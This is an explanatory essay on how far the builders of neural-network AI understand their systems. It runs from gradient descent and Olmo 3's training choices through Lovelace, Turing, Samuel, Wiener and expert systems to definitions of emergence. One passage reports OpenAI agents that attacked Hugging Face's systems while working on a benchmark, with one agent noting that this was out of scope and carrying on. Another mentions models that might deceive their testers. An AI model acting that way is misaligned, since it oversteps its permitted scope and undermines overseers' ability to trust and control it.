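# Whether advanced AI systems are designed or emerge, and how far their builders understand them

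## What engineers specify and what training settles

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, a body of data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the function does well by that measure. The finished system is a human artefact in the ordinary sense, since companies plan it, pay for it and sell it, but the people who build such systems say they cannot fully explain how the systems work.

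Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are right to be concerned when they learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Geneva summit in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Interpretability is research into why a model produces the output it does. By September 2026, every leading laboratory had a team working to find out what its own AI was doing, according to a later Axios column, *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

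Engineers can build an AI system without understanding it partly because they specify only some of it and training determines the rest, and partly because they can understand a system in one sense but not in another.

### One step of training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Adjusting the weights changes what the same network computes. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares them to a shower's temperature knobs, which training turns a little at a time. The weights start at random values, so an untrained network puts out noise.

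Training needs a number for how badly the network is doing, which engineers call the error or loss, and a rule for turning the knobs. The smallest possible case has one weight, *w*, and one input, *x*, and its prediction is *wx*. Suppose that *x* is 2, that the right answer is 6, and that *w* happens to start at 1. The prediction is then 2, and the squared error is:

(*wx* − 6)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

The rule also needs the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as *w* rises:

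2*x*(*wx* − 6) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. The procedure subtracts the slope times a small step size from *w*. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, the new prediction is 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, a value nobody entered, where the error is zero.

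This is gradient descent. Engineers choose the step size. At 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would overshoot to *w* = 5.8 and the error would rise to 31.36. A real network has billions of weights and needs a slope for each. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates these slopes by passing the error backwards through the layers, and then all the weights move at once.

If a network has only one weight and training sets it to three, anyone can see that the network multiplies its input by three. Larger networks are harder to read because each weight contributes to a great many computations and its value means little by itself.

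A language model's training objective, the quantity that training reduces, is usually its error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", which is followed by "sugar" in the training data. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "sugar" got a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If training later raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Because the text itself contains the right answers, developers can train on trillions of tokens without paying anyone to label them.

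The loss that engineers watch during training is an average over thousands of such predictions, so it can hide a lot of detail. Trott describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and co-authors compared small language models, at many points in their training, with simple tables of word counts. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer and longer runs of words. That order came from the objective and the data, without anyone having scheduled it.

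Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then shape the model's behaviour through tuning, which covers all later training. For example, they train it to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Tuning has also become a main source of new ability. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, improvements increasingly come from this later stage.

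### The choices behind one model

Commercial developers publish little about their choices, so the clearest example comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, including their training data and intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion weights.

Much of the team's work went into the data. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for length, symbols, repetition, language and similar criteria cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the text into 24 topics, discarded the worst 40 per cent of each topic by a quality score, and repeated the best material up to seven times. For the network, they used the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in which each token can draw on information from earlier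 ones. In three out of four layers, they limited this range to 4,096 tokens. The initial pretraining ran over 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, and updated every weight somewhat under 700,000 times.

Tuning followed in three stages. The model first imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempted tasks and received a reward when its answer passed a check. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost an estimated $2.75 million.

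| Part of the system | Settled by | In the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | People | A transformer of a chosen size and layout |
| Data | People | Web pages, academic papers, code and other text, in chosen proportions |
| Objective | People | In pretraining, a low error in predicting the next token |
| Optimiser (the rule for changing weights) | People | Among its settings, a peak step size of 0.0006 and the batch size |
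| Tuning examples and rewards | People | Worked answers, ranked pairs, checkable tasks |
| Weights | Training | 32 billion values, from a random start |
| Features | Training | Patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as a concept |
| Circuits | Training | Groups of connected parts that together carry out a step of computation |
| Many capabilities | Training, within limits that people's choices set | Whatever the model can do that no one trained it for in particular |

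The last row needs some care because Ettinger and colleagues chose data to make the model good at mathematics and code, so those abilities were hardly surprising. But they did not choose how the network would do the mathematics.

The same engineering choices can produce different weights, because the weights start at random values. Trott describes a study by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) of openly published models that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in those starting values. The models' predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again, and this final convergence was much clearer in the larger models. This suggests that engineers' choices determine a large network's predictions more tightly than its weights. However, the study compared outputs, and two networks can reach the same answer in different ways.

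### Two senses of design

"Design" can mean two things here. One is designing the process that produces a system, which means choosing the architecture, data, objective and tuning. The other is specifying the mechanism, which means deciding, part by part, how the finished system works.

In ordinary software, programmers specify what the program does. Amodei's example is a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote that function into it. An explainer on language models from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes a similar comparison with cars. Engineers can more or less explain a car by studying its parts, and can replace a part that fails. For a language model, programmers specify the general algorithm by which it learns, but not how it arrives at a result. Trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the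 verb "bring" takes an object, though no one enters either the fact or the rule.

In the one-weight example, an engineer could have either trained *w* or set it to 3. For a system that holds a conversation, only training is practical, because nobody knows which billions of numbers to write. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The same contrast underlies the saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", which Amodei credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

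Engineers can also constrain a mechanism without specifying it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained under a rule that forced the vast majority of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The researchers hoped this would make the models' workings simpler and easier to understand, and it did for simple tasks. In one task, a model had to close a piece of Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers found a small circuit that detects the type of the opening mark and copies it to the end. The circuit could still do the task when the rest of the network was removed, and the model failed when the circuit's few connections were removed. The researchers chose the rule about zeros, the data and the objective,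 and training produced the method of copying the mark.

### Four kinds of understanding

People who say that builders do not understand an AI system may mean that the builders lack any of four abilities. The first is knowing the procedure, which means being able to state the data, the objective, the settings and the order of the stages that produced the system. The second is predicting the system's behaviour. The third is explaining the mechanism, which means showing, in terms a person can follow, how the weights turn a particular input into a particular output. The fourth is controlling the result, which means getting the system to do what its makers intend, even in situations they did not foresee.

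People can often produce, predict and control an effect that they cannot fully explain. An anaesthetist knows how to put a patient under, can predict that the patient will feel nothing, and can deepen or lighten the effect, but scientists do not fully understand why the drugs switch off awareness. This example suggests that Amodei goes too far in calling the ignorance of AI builders "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", although the puzzle of anaesthesia lies partly in the patient's brain, which nobody built. People can also explain things they cannot control, as when a meteorologist explains a hailstorm but can do nothing to stop it.

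Some definitions of understanding combine explanation, prediction and control. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. This is a sensible test of an explanation, but it can give the impression that developers must explain a network before they can predict or control it. In practice, they achieve a fair amount of both by trial and error.

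Builders know the training procedure. They wrote the code, chose the data, and can look up every weight. Outsiders often lack this access. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 selected models. Developers of 27 models released the weights but only limited material on how they made them. Developers of the other 14 also gave substantial access to training code and to data or information about it. The audit excludes closed commercial models, whose weights are secret too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the most open releases, which includes the data mixtures, code, settings and intermediate versions for every major stage, as the Olmo team's release had.

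Engineers can know a training procedure without knowing why it works. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of tuning, and especially of training by reward, is less developed, so they had to find good settings by experiment. For the first tuning stage, they tried four step sizes in parallel and evaluated the results before choosing a version.

Developers can only partly predict how a model will behave. After testing it on thousands of questions, they can say roughly how well it will do on more of the same kind. Amodei argues that, without insight into mechanisms, builders "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that they never intended. His claim is much more convincing for such behaviour than for behaviour in general, where it would be wrong because testing does predict a lot. If a model were inclined to deceive its testers, its conduct in the test would be poor evidence of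 what it does elsewhere, and Amodei likens relying on such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

Control is partial too. The Olmo team could steer abilities through the data without any account of the circuits involved. In trials with small models, a mixture heavy in code cut the error on programming tasks from 0.592 to 0.481 bits per byte (a relative of the next-token loss), and a mixture heavy in mathematics cut the error on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.586. But such steering has failed badly elsewhere. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents with a benchmark to solve instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" and concluded that the agents should continue. OpenAI knew fully how it had trained the agents, but this knowledge did not prevent the attack.

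Builders most clearly lack an explanation of the mechanism, though some researchers dispute even this. Trott recalls a reviewer who criticised one of his manuscripts on the grounds that the workings of transformer language models are already more or less known. The reviewer is partly right, since anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication from input to output. But even a complete list of multiplications does not show which of them make the model respect grammar, or what would change if some of them were different. Trott calls this a gap between levels of analysis. People know the exact operations and, in general, what the components do, but they need experiments to learn which behaviours a given component serves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the OpenAI paper behind the quotation-mark experiment, supports his view, saying of neural networks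 in general that "we still understand very little about how they work".

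## 1843 to 1990: Whether a machine can do what its maker did not foresee

Long before anyone trained a large neural network, people disagreed about whether a machine could do anything its maker had not already worked out. The dispute began with the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage lectured on it in Turin in August 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the account into English the next year and, working closely with Babbage, added long notes of her own. Nobody ever built a full-scale engine, so her notes remain the most comprehensive description of its more advanced powers, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

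In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth. She thought it might work on things other than numbers, if people could express the relations between those things in a suitable form. She also thought that preparing mathematics for the engine would improve people's understanding of the mathematics, but she credited any discovery to the people rather than the engine.

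Knowing how to order a machine to do something can mean either designing the process or specifying the mechanism. The difference hardly mattered on the Analytical Engine, because a programmer would have had to set out the operations one by one, but it matters a great deal for a machine that changes its own rules as it runs.

Lovelace's claim still has defenders. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* repeats it almost word for word, arguing that every computer instruction reduces to elementary operations on ones and zeros. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether anyone knew what those operations would produce together.

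### Turing's three replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a machine could hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person. He went through a list of objections, including several versions of Lovelace's. He thought the version most worth answering was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that, in his experience, machines surprised him all the time.

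Turing admitted that machines surprised him because he calculated hastily. He would assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that such surprises did the machine no credit, and they would have had a point. Surprise depends on how much the observer has calculated, so it is a weak test of originality, although later writers made it a criterion of emergence.

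His second reply is better. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Checkers (draughts) is a counterexample. Its rules fit on a page, but Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that exploring every possible line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. A machine that works out such consequences can therefore produce results its maker did not know. But this only partly answers Lovelace, because a machine that calculates the next large prime number does the same, and its maker still knows how it works.

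Turing's third reply describes a machine whose maker would not know how it works. He guessed that a program capable of playing his imitation game would need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years. He proposed instead to write a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then to teach it. Rewards and punishments would make the behaviour that preceded them more or less likely to be repeated. The experimenter would also try out one child machine after another and keep the better ones, a process Turing compared to evolution. He reported that he had already taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

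Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. This contrast made Lovelace's claim look strange to him. Developers now are close to the position Turing expected, with some ability to predict a learning machine but not to explain it. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) quotes the same passage and adds that the builders of chatbots seem as stumped as everyone else by how their systems behave. That is too strong, because developers can predict a good deal from testing.

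According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing did not conceive of machine intelligence without learning, and he expected even human-like mistakes to come from the learning process, without anyone coaching the machine to make them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and holds that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. This is an interpretation, but it fits Turing's low opinion of trickery.

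Others had similar ideas. Oliver Selfridge, an American pioneer of pattern recognition, argued in 1955 that a program could make good decisions even if its programmer did not adequately understand them, as long as it could identify what mattered to the decision. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a study of machine learning in the early 1950s, traces the idea to him. These ideas lacked the example of a machine that had visibly learned something its maker did not know.

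### How a program learned checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time building a checkers program. It chose its moves by looking ahead, normally at least three moves and never more than twenty. The search rarely reached the end of the game, so the program used a formula to score the positions it did reach. The formula was a sum of terms that each measured a property of the board, such as control of the centre, and each term had a weight that set how much it counted.

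The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose the opponent's replies to move A led to scores of +8 or −3, and its replies to move B led to +4 or +2. The program would choose B, because B's worst outcome was +2 and A's was −3, and it would give the present position a score of +2.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler kind, the program stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score already accounted for three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. This improved its play without changing its criteria for a good position.

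The second kind, which Samuel called learning by generalisation, changed the formula. He had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula as it played, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. At each turn, Alpha compared the score its formula had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the earlier score was −1 and the new one was +2, the difference of +3 suggested that the formula had scored the position too low. The terms that had counted in Alpha's favour probably deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less.

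A single comparison is weak evidence, so Alpha kept a running record of how well the sign of each term matched the sign of these differences. It set the weights from these correlations, giving the largest weight to the term with the strongest correlation. If a term's sign was usually the opposite of the difference's, Alpha reversed the term's sign.

The program also changed which terms it used. Samuel had listed 38, and the formula used 16 at a time. If a term repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in the next one. Whenever Alpha won a game, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta. After Alpha had done badly in three games, the program set the weight of its leading term to zero, a crude way to move Alpha away from a formula that small adjustments could not improve.

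Samuel did not let learning change one term, the piece advantage, which is how many more pieces the program has than its opponent. He explained that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the task.

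In 1959, Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, a program could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote it. He had supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of possibly relevant terms, but not their correct signs or relative weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger version of the program, but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

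Samuel could read the weights even though he had not chosen them. The finished formula was a short list of terms he had defined, each with a number beside it, so he could explain why the program rated one position above another. But he could not predict which move it would make without doing the same search, which is the kind of ignorance Turing's second reply describes.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

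Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew more alarming conclusions from programs like Samuel's. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

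Wiener distinguished machines that always weigh the features of a position in the same way from machines that use their past games to improve the weighting. He wrote that the second kind could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours. He thought they showed originality in both their tactics and their weighting, and that they "most definitely" escaped the completely effective control of their makers. He also noted that they played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy at every stage of the game.

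Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. A driver may likewise notice a danger too late to brake before hitting a wall. Wiener therefore thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough, because its operators also needed to know in time that they should stop it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because they get no information about where their limbs are.

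Wiener's other warning was that a machine might be given the wrong goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to conduct nuclear war from war games, since nobody could let it learn from real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

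Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces nothing "which has not been put in". Any intentions it seemed to have were its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that followed from these by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise either believed in magic or denied that people have free will. The quarrel reached the newspapers. IBM experts denied that "electronic brains" threatened to take over the world, according to a 1960 headline reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

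Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about machines' goals than their language suggests. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner specified, and Samuel's give-away checkers would go wrong in the same way. Neither example requires the machine to have a will. They disagreed more sharply over whether people who give a machine a purpose know what the result will be.

Later systems support Samuel's claim that machines do not work by magic. A language model performs only the arithmetic that its code, weights and inputs determine, and people choose its training objective. Support is much weaker for his claim that a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions. OpenAI gave its agents a benchmark to solve, and they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Samuel could have called the attack a subsidiary intention, because it followed from the task. But if the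 programmer's intentions include whatever a system does in pursuit of a task, even acts the programmer would have forbidden, his claim becomes empty and offers no reassurance.

Wiener's argument has held up better, especially on timing, because researchers who explain some part of a trained network usually do so after training has finished, and often after the public has begun to use it. His warning about purposes has held up too. But his evidence in 1960 did not fully support his thesis. He wrote that the new techniques removed from the designer's mind "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reached its conclusions. This description fits a large neural network far better than a checkers formula with 16 terms. Samuel also still had practical control of his program, since he could stop it, rewrite it or make it play give-away checkers by changing one sign.

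Samuel never came to share Wiener's concern. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" with fears that had proved largely unjustified. That was a reasonable reading of the record in 1981. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a work on AI in education, says that practitioners largely missed the significance of the gap in speed between machines and people until machine learning was used outside the laboratory. It adds that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has since returned to Wiener's observations to question the field's basic assumptions.

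### Systems that people wrote by hand

If builders lose their understanding of a machine when it learns, they might avoid this by writing down all the knowledge it uses. Most commercial AI of the 1980s used this approach, in the form of expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Under one rule, if an organism was round, grew in chains and kept the dye in a standard laboratory stain, there was evidence, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale up to 1, that it was a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, then tried to establish their conditions by using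 other rules or asking the doctor.

This made its reasoning easy to display. When MYCIN requested a piece of information, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing "HOW" showed the rules behind a conclusion. These rules had actually produced the advice, so the explanation was faithful, which a chatbot's account of its own reasoning may not be.

Even so, MYCIN could not explain why its rules were true. William Clancey, who worked on the system, illustrated this in 1983 with a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth. The experts knew this reason, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN could quote the rule to a doctor but could not work out when an exception might be justified. Its builders had specified the mechanism completely, but much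 of their understanding was not in the program.

XCON ran into a different problem, the difficulty of maintaining it. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in many combinations of parts. XCON checked each customer's order for missing components and worked out how the parts should fit together. It started with several hundred rules. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in a paper on maintaining XCON that it had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and that roughly half of them changed every year.

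Some of that work was unavoidable because Digital kept bringing out new products, but the form of the program added to it. Each rule applied when a certain combination of facts held, and it then changed the facts, which could trigger other rules or prevent them from applying. An engineer could read a new rule in a minute and still not know what it would do among thousands of others. Digital eventually developed a new method for organising the rules to keep the system under control. People had written every line of XCON, but again, they could know the rules without knowing their consequences. Creative Computing (1977) had already warned against assuming that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do.

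Programming by hand was also limited because people often cannot say what they know. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, quoted Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote that the basis on which someone classifies things is often "unknown even to himself". But a programmer who wants a machine to recognise a face or a spoken word by rule has to state the rule.

### The family-tree network

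Samuel had mentioned another approach in 1959, which was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought it might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he judged that practical machines of this kind were a long way off and that his own method was much more efficient. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature*. The paper made backpropagation widely known, and one of its examples was a small network that learned about two families.

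The network learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve members. The two family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew, connected the members of each family. For each fact, the network was given a person and a relation and had to name everyone who fit. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, it had to answer "Jennifer" and "Margaret". It was trained on 100 of the 104 facts.

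The network had 24 input units, one for each person, and another 12 for relations. For "Colin", Colin's unit was on and the other 23 were off. Nothing in this code showed that Colin was English, young or related to anybody. The person units fed into six hidden units, so called because they are neither inputs nor outputs, and the relation units fed into another six. Both groups fed into 12 units in the middle, which led through six more to 24 output units, again one for each person. The 576 connections between units all began with small random weights.

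Training went through the 100 facts 1,500 times. It adjusted the weights by gradient descent and shrank each weight slightly at every change, so only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large. When the authors examined the six hidden units that received the person's name, they found that one mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

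No one had entered any of these categories, but training would find them because they help the network narrow down the answer. English people in the example have only English relatives, so a unit that registers nationality rules out half of the possible answers. A father is one generation above his child, so the network can work out the answer's generation from the person's generation and the relation in the question. Six units could have held an arbitrary code for 24 people, but then the network could not have reused what it had learned about one person for another. The other units mostly ignored nationality, so English people and their Italian counterparts had similar codes. What the network learned about one family therefore helped it with the other, and it could complete most of the facts held back from training.

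Lovelace's sentence is true of this network in that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams knew how to order it to reduce its error, which it did, but false in that it came to represent nationality and generation without being ordered to. If they had been willing to wire in those categories by hand, they would not have needed backpropagation. But they did give the two families the same shape, force each name through only six units and penalise useless weights, and each of these choices encouraged the network to find shared structure. They could also recognise what it had found, because they had drawn both family trees themselves.

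## 1972 to 2018: Emergence defined, and tested on evolved machines

Nobody told the family-tree network about nationality, yet one of its units came to separate the English from the Italians. People often call such a result emergent. The word has several definitions, and a result can be emergent under one of them and not under another. (Research on language models has since added one more, for abilities that appear only in larger models.)

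The loosest definition requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, adopts it for a review that runs from physics to sociology. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a single gold atom is not. He adds that nobody has established whether an emergent property must also be unpredictable. Nearly everything meets this definition. The philosopher David Chalmers (1990), in *Thoughts on emergence*, pointed out that filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. A car would too, because it can carry a family and none of its parts can, even though engineers specify cars part by part.

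### Known laws and unexplained wholes

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that people who know those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. Scientists may trace a phenomenon back to the laws even though they could not have predicted it from them.

Some of his examples were molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base by a quantum effect called tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody has observed the flip at a measurable rate, though theory implies it would eventually happen. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and for practical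 purposes never flips. The laws governing all four molecules are symmetric between left and right, but a chemist who studies sugar has to ignore this symmetry, which is essential for understanding ammonia.

Superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance, took longer to explain. According to Anderson, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before they explained it. Something emergent in his sense can therefore be hard to explain without being permanently beyond understanding.

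### What only a simulation can show

Another philosopher, Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, wanted a definition of emergence that did not depend on how much anyone knew. He considered a system of many parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but can be derived only by simulating the system. Simulating the system means applying the rule over and over and seeing what happens.

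His main example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Suppose the only living cells are three in a horizontal row. The middle one has two living neighbours and survives. The end ones have one each and die. The cells just above and below the middle each have three and come alive, so the row becomes vertical. The next step turns it back, so anyone can predict the pattern after a million steps without working through them.

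The R pentomino, a pattern of five connected cells, does not allow this. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders, which are five-cell patterns that move diagonally across the grid. It would grow for ever if it kept producing gliders that nothing destroyed. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps and fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

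A mathematical argument supports this. Conway proved that Life patterns can act as logic gates and that these gates can form a computer able to run any algorithm. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so no method can determine for every Life pattern whether it will ever settle down. This does not prove that the R pentomino has no shortcut, because a method that fails for some patterns may work for a particular one. Researchers who call a property weakly emergent often rely on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut yet.

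Weak emergence limits prediction even when the mechanism is fully known. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, and a player can know it without knowing what a pattern will do. Samuel was in a similar position with the formula in his checkers program.

Strong emergence is a more radical idea. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the parts, even in principle. The Game of Life has no such properties, because a being with enough computing power could work out every glider. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case in nature. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain, he argues, still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional basic laws that connect physical states with experience. Many philosophers reject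 the argument, and Bedau found strong emergence in general "uncomfortably like magic". He also noted that its defenders kept citing the same papers on cells and consciousness, most of them about 25 years old, which he took as a sign that no working science depended on the idea.

A computer's output follows from its program, its data and its inputs, including any random numbers, so its behaviour can be weakly emergent at most, whatever one thinks about consciousness. People who call a machine's behaviour emergent sometimes seem to imply strong emergence, as if something had entered the machine from outside.

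### Design, observation and surprise

By the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build systems that behave like living things, were using the word freely. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer looks for the bug. When a population of simulated creatures does, its makers may announce emergence and move on. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made this complaint in 1999 and proposed a test with three conditions:

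1. **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing how its parts interact locally, in a language the test calls L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes what the whole system does over time, in a different language, L2.
3. **Surprise.** The link between the interactions described in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer.

Langton's ant, a simple program, shows how the test works. The ant moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. These rules are the whole design in L1, which describes only single moves. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The word "highway" belongs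 to L2 because the rules don't refer to one. People who know the rules are still surprised to see the highway appear.

| System | Design | Observed behaviour | Verdict in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Each wasp places bricks according to the bricks near it | Elaborate nests, much like real ones | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | Repaint the cell, turn, move on | A highway | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading, stay near them | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, arguably not any more |
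| Mobile robot | Avoid obstacles and seek walls | The robot follows walls | Not emergent, because the result is easy to deduce |

The test's first condition requires that somebody designed the system, so saying that a system "emerged" in this sense cannot imply that nobody designed it. Ronald and colleagues deliberately restricted the test to artificial systems, so it does not apply to Anderson's molecules.

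Chalmers had also defined emergence in relation to design, but in terms of the designer's goals instead of an observer's surprise. He called a property emergent if it is interesting and arises in a designed system without being one of the designer's goals. His example was a computer that becomes overloaded when about 35 people are using it. The figure of 35 follows from the design but is not part of it.

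One objection to the surprise test is that surprise wears off. According to the entry for the birds, people in computer graphics had used the three rules so often that flocking no longer surprised anyone, though the rules had not changed. If emergence disappears when observers become better informed, it does not seem to be a property of the flock. Turing had met the same difficulty when he admitted that machines surprised him because he calculated hastily.

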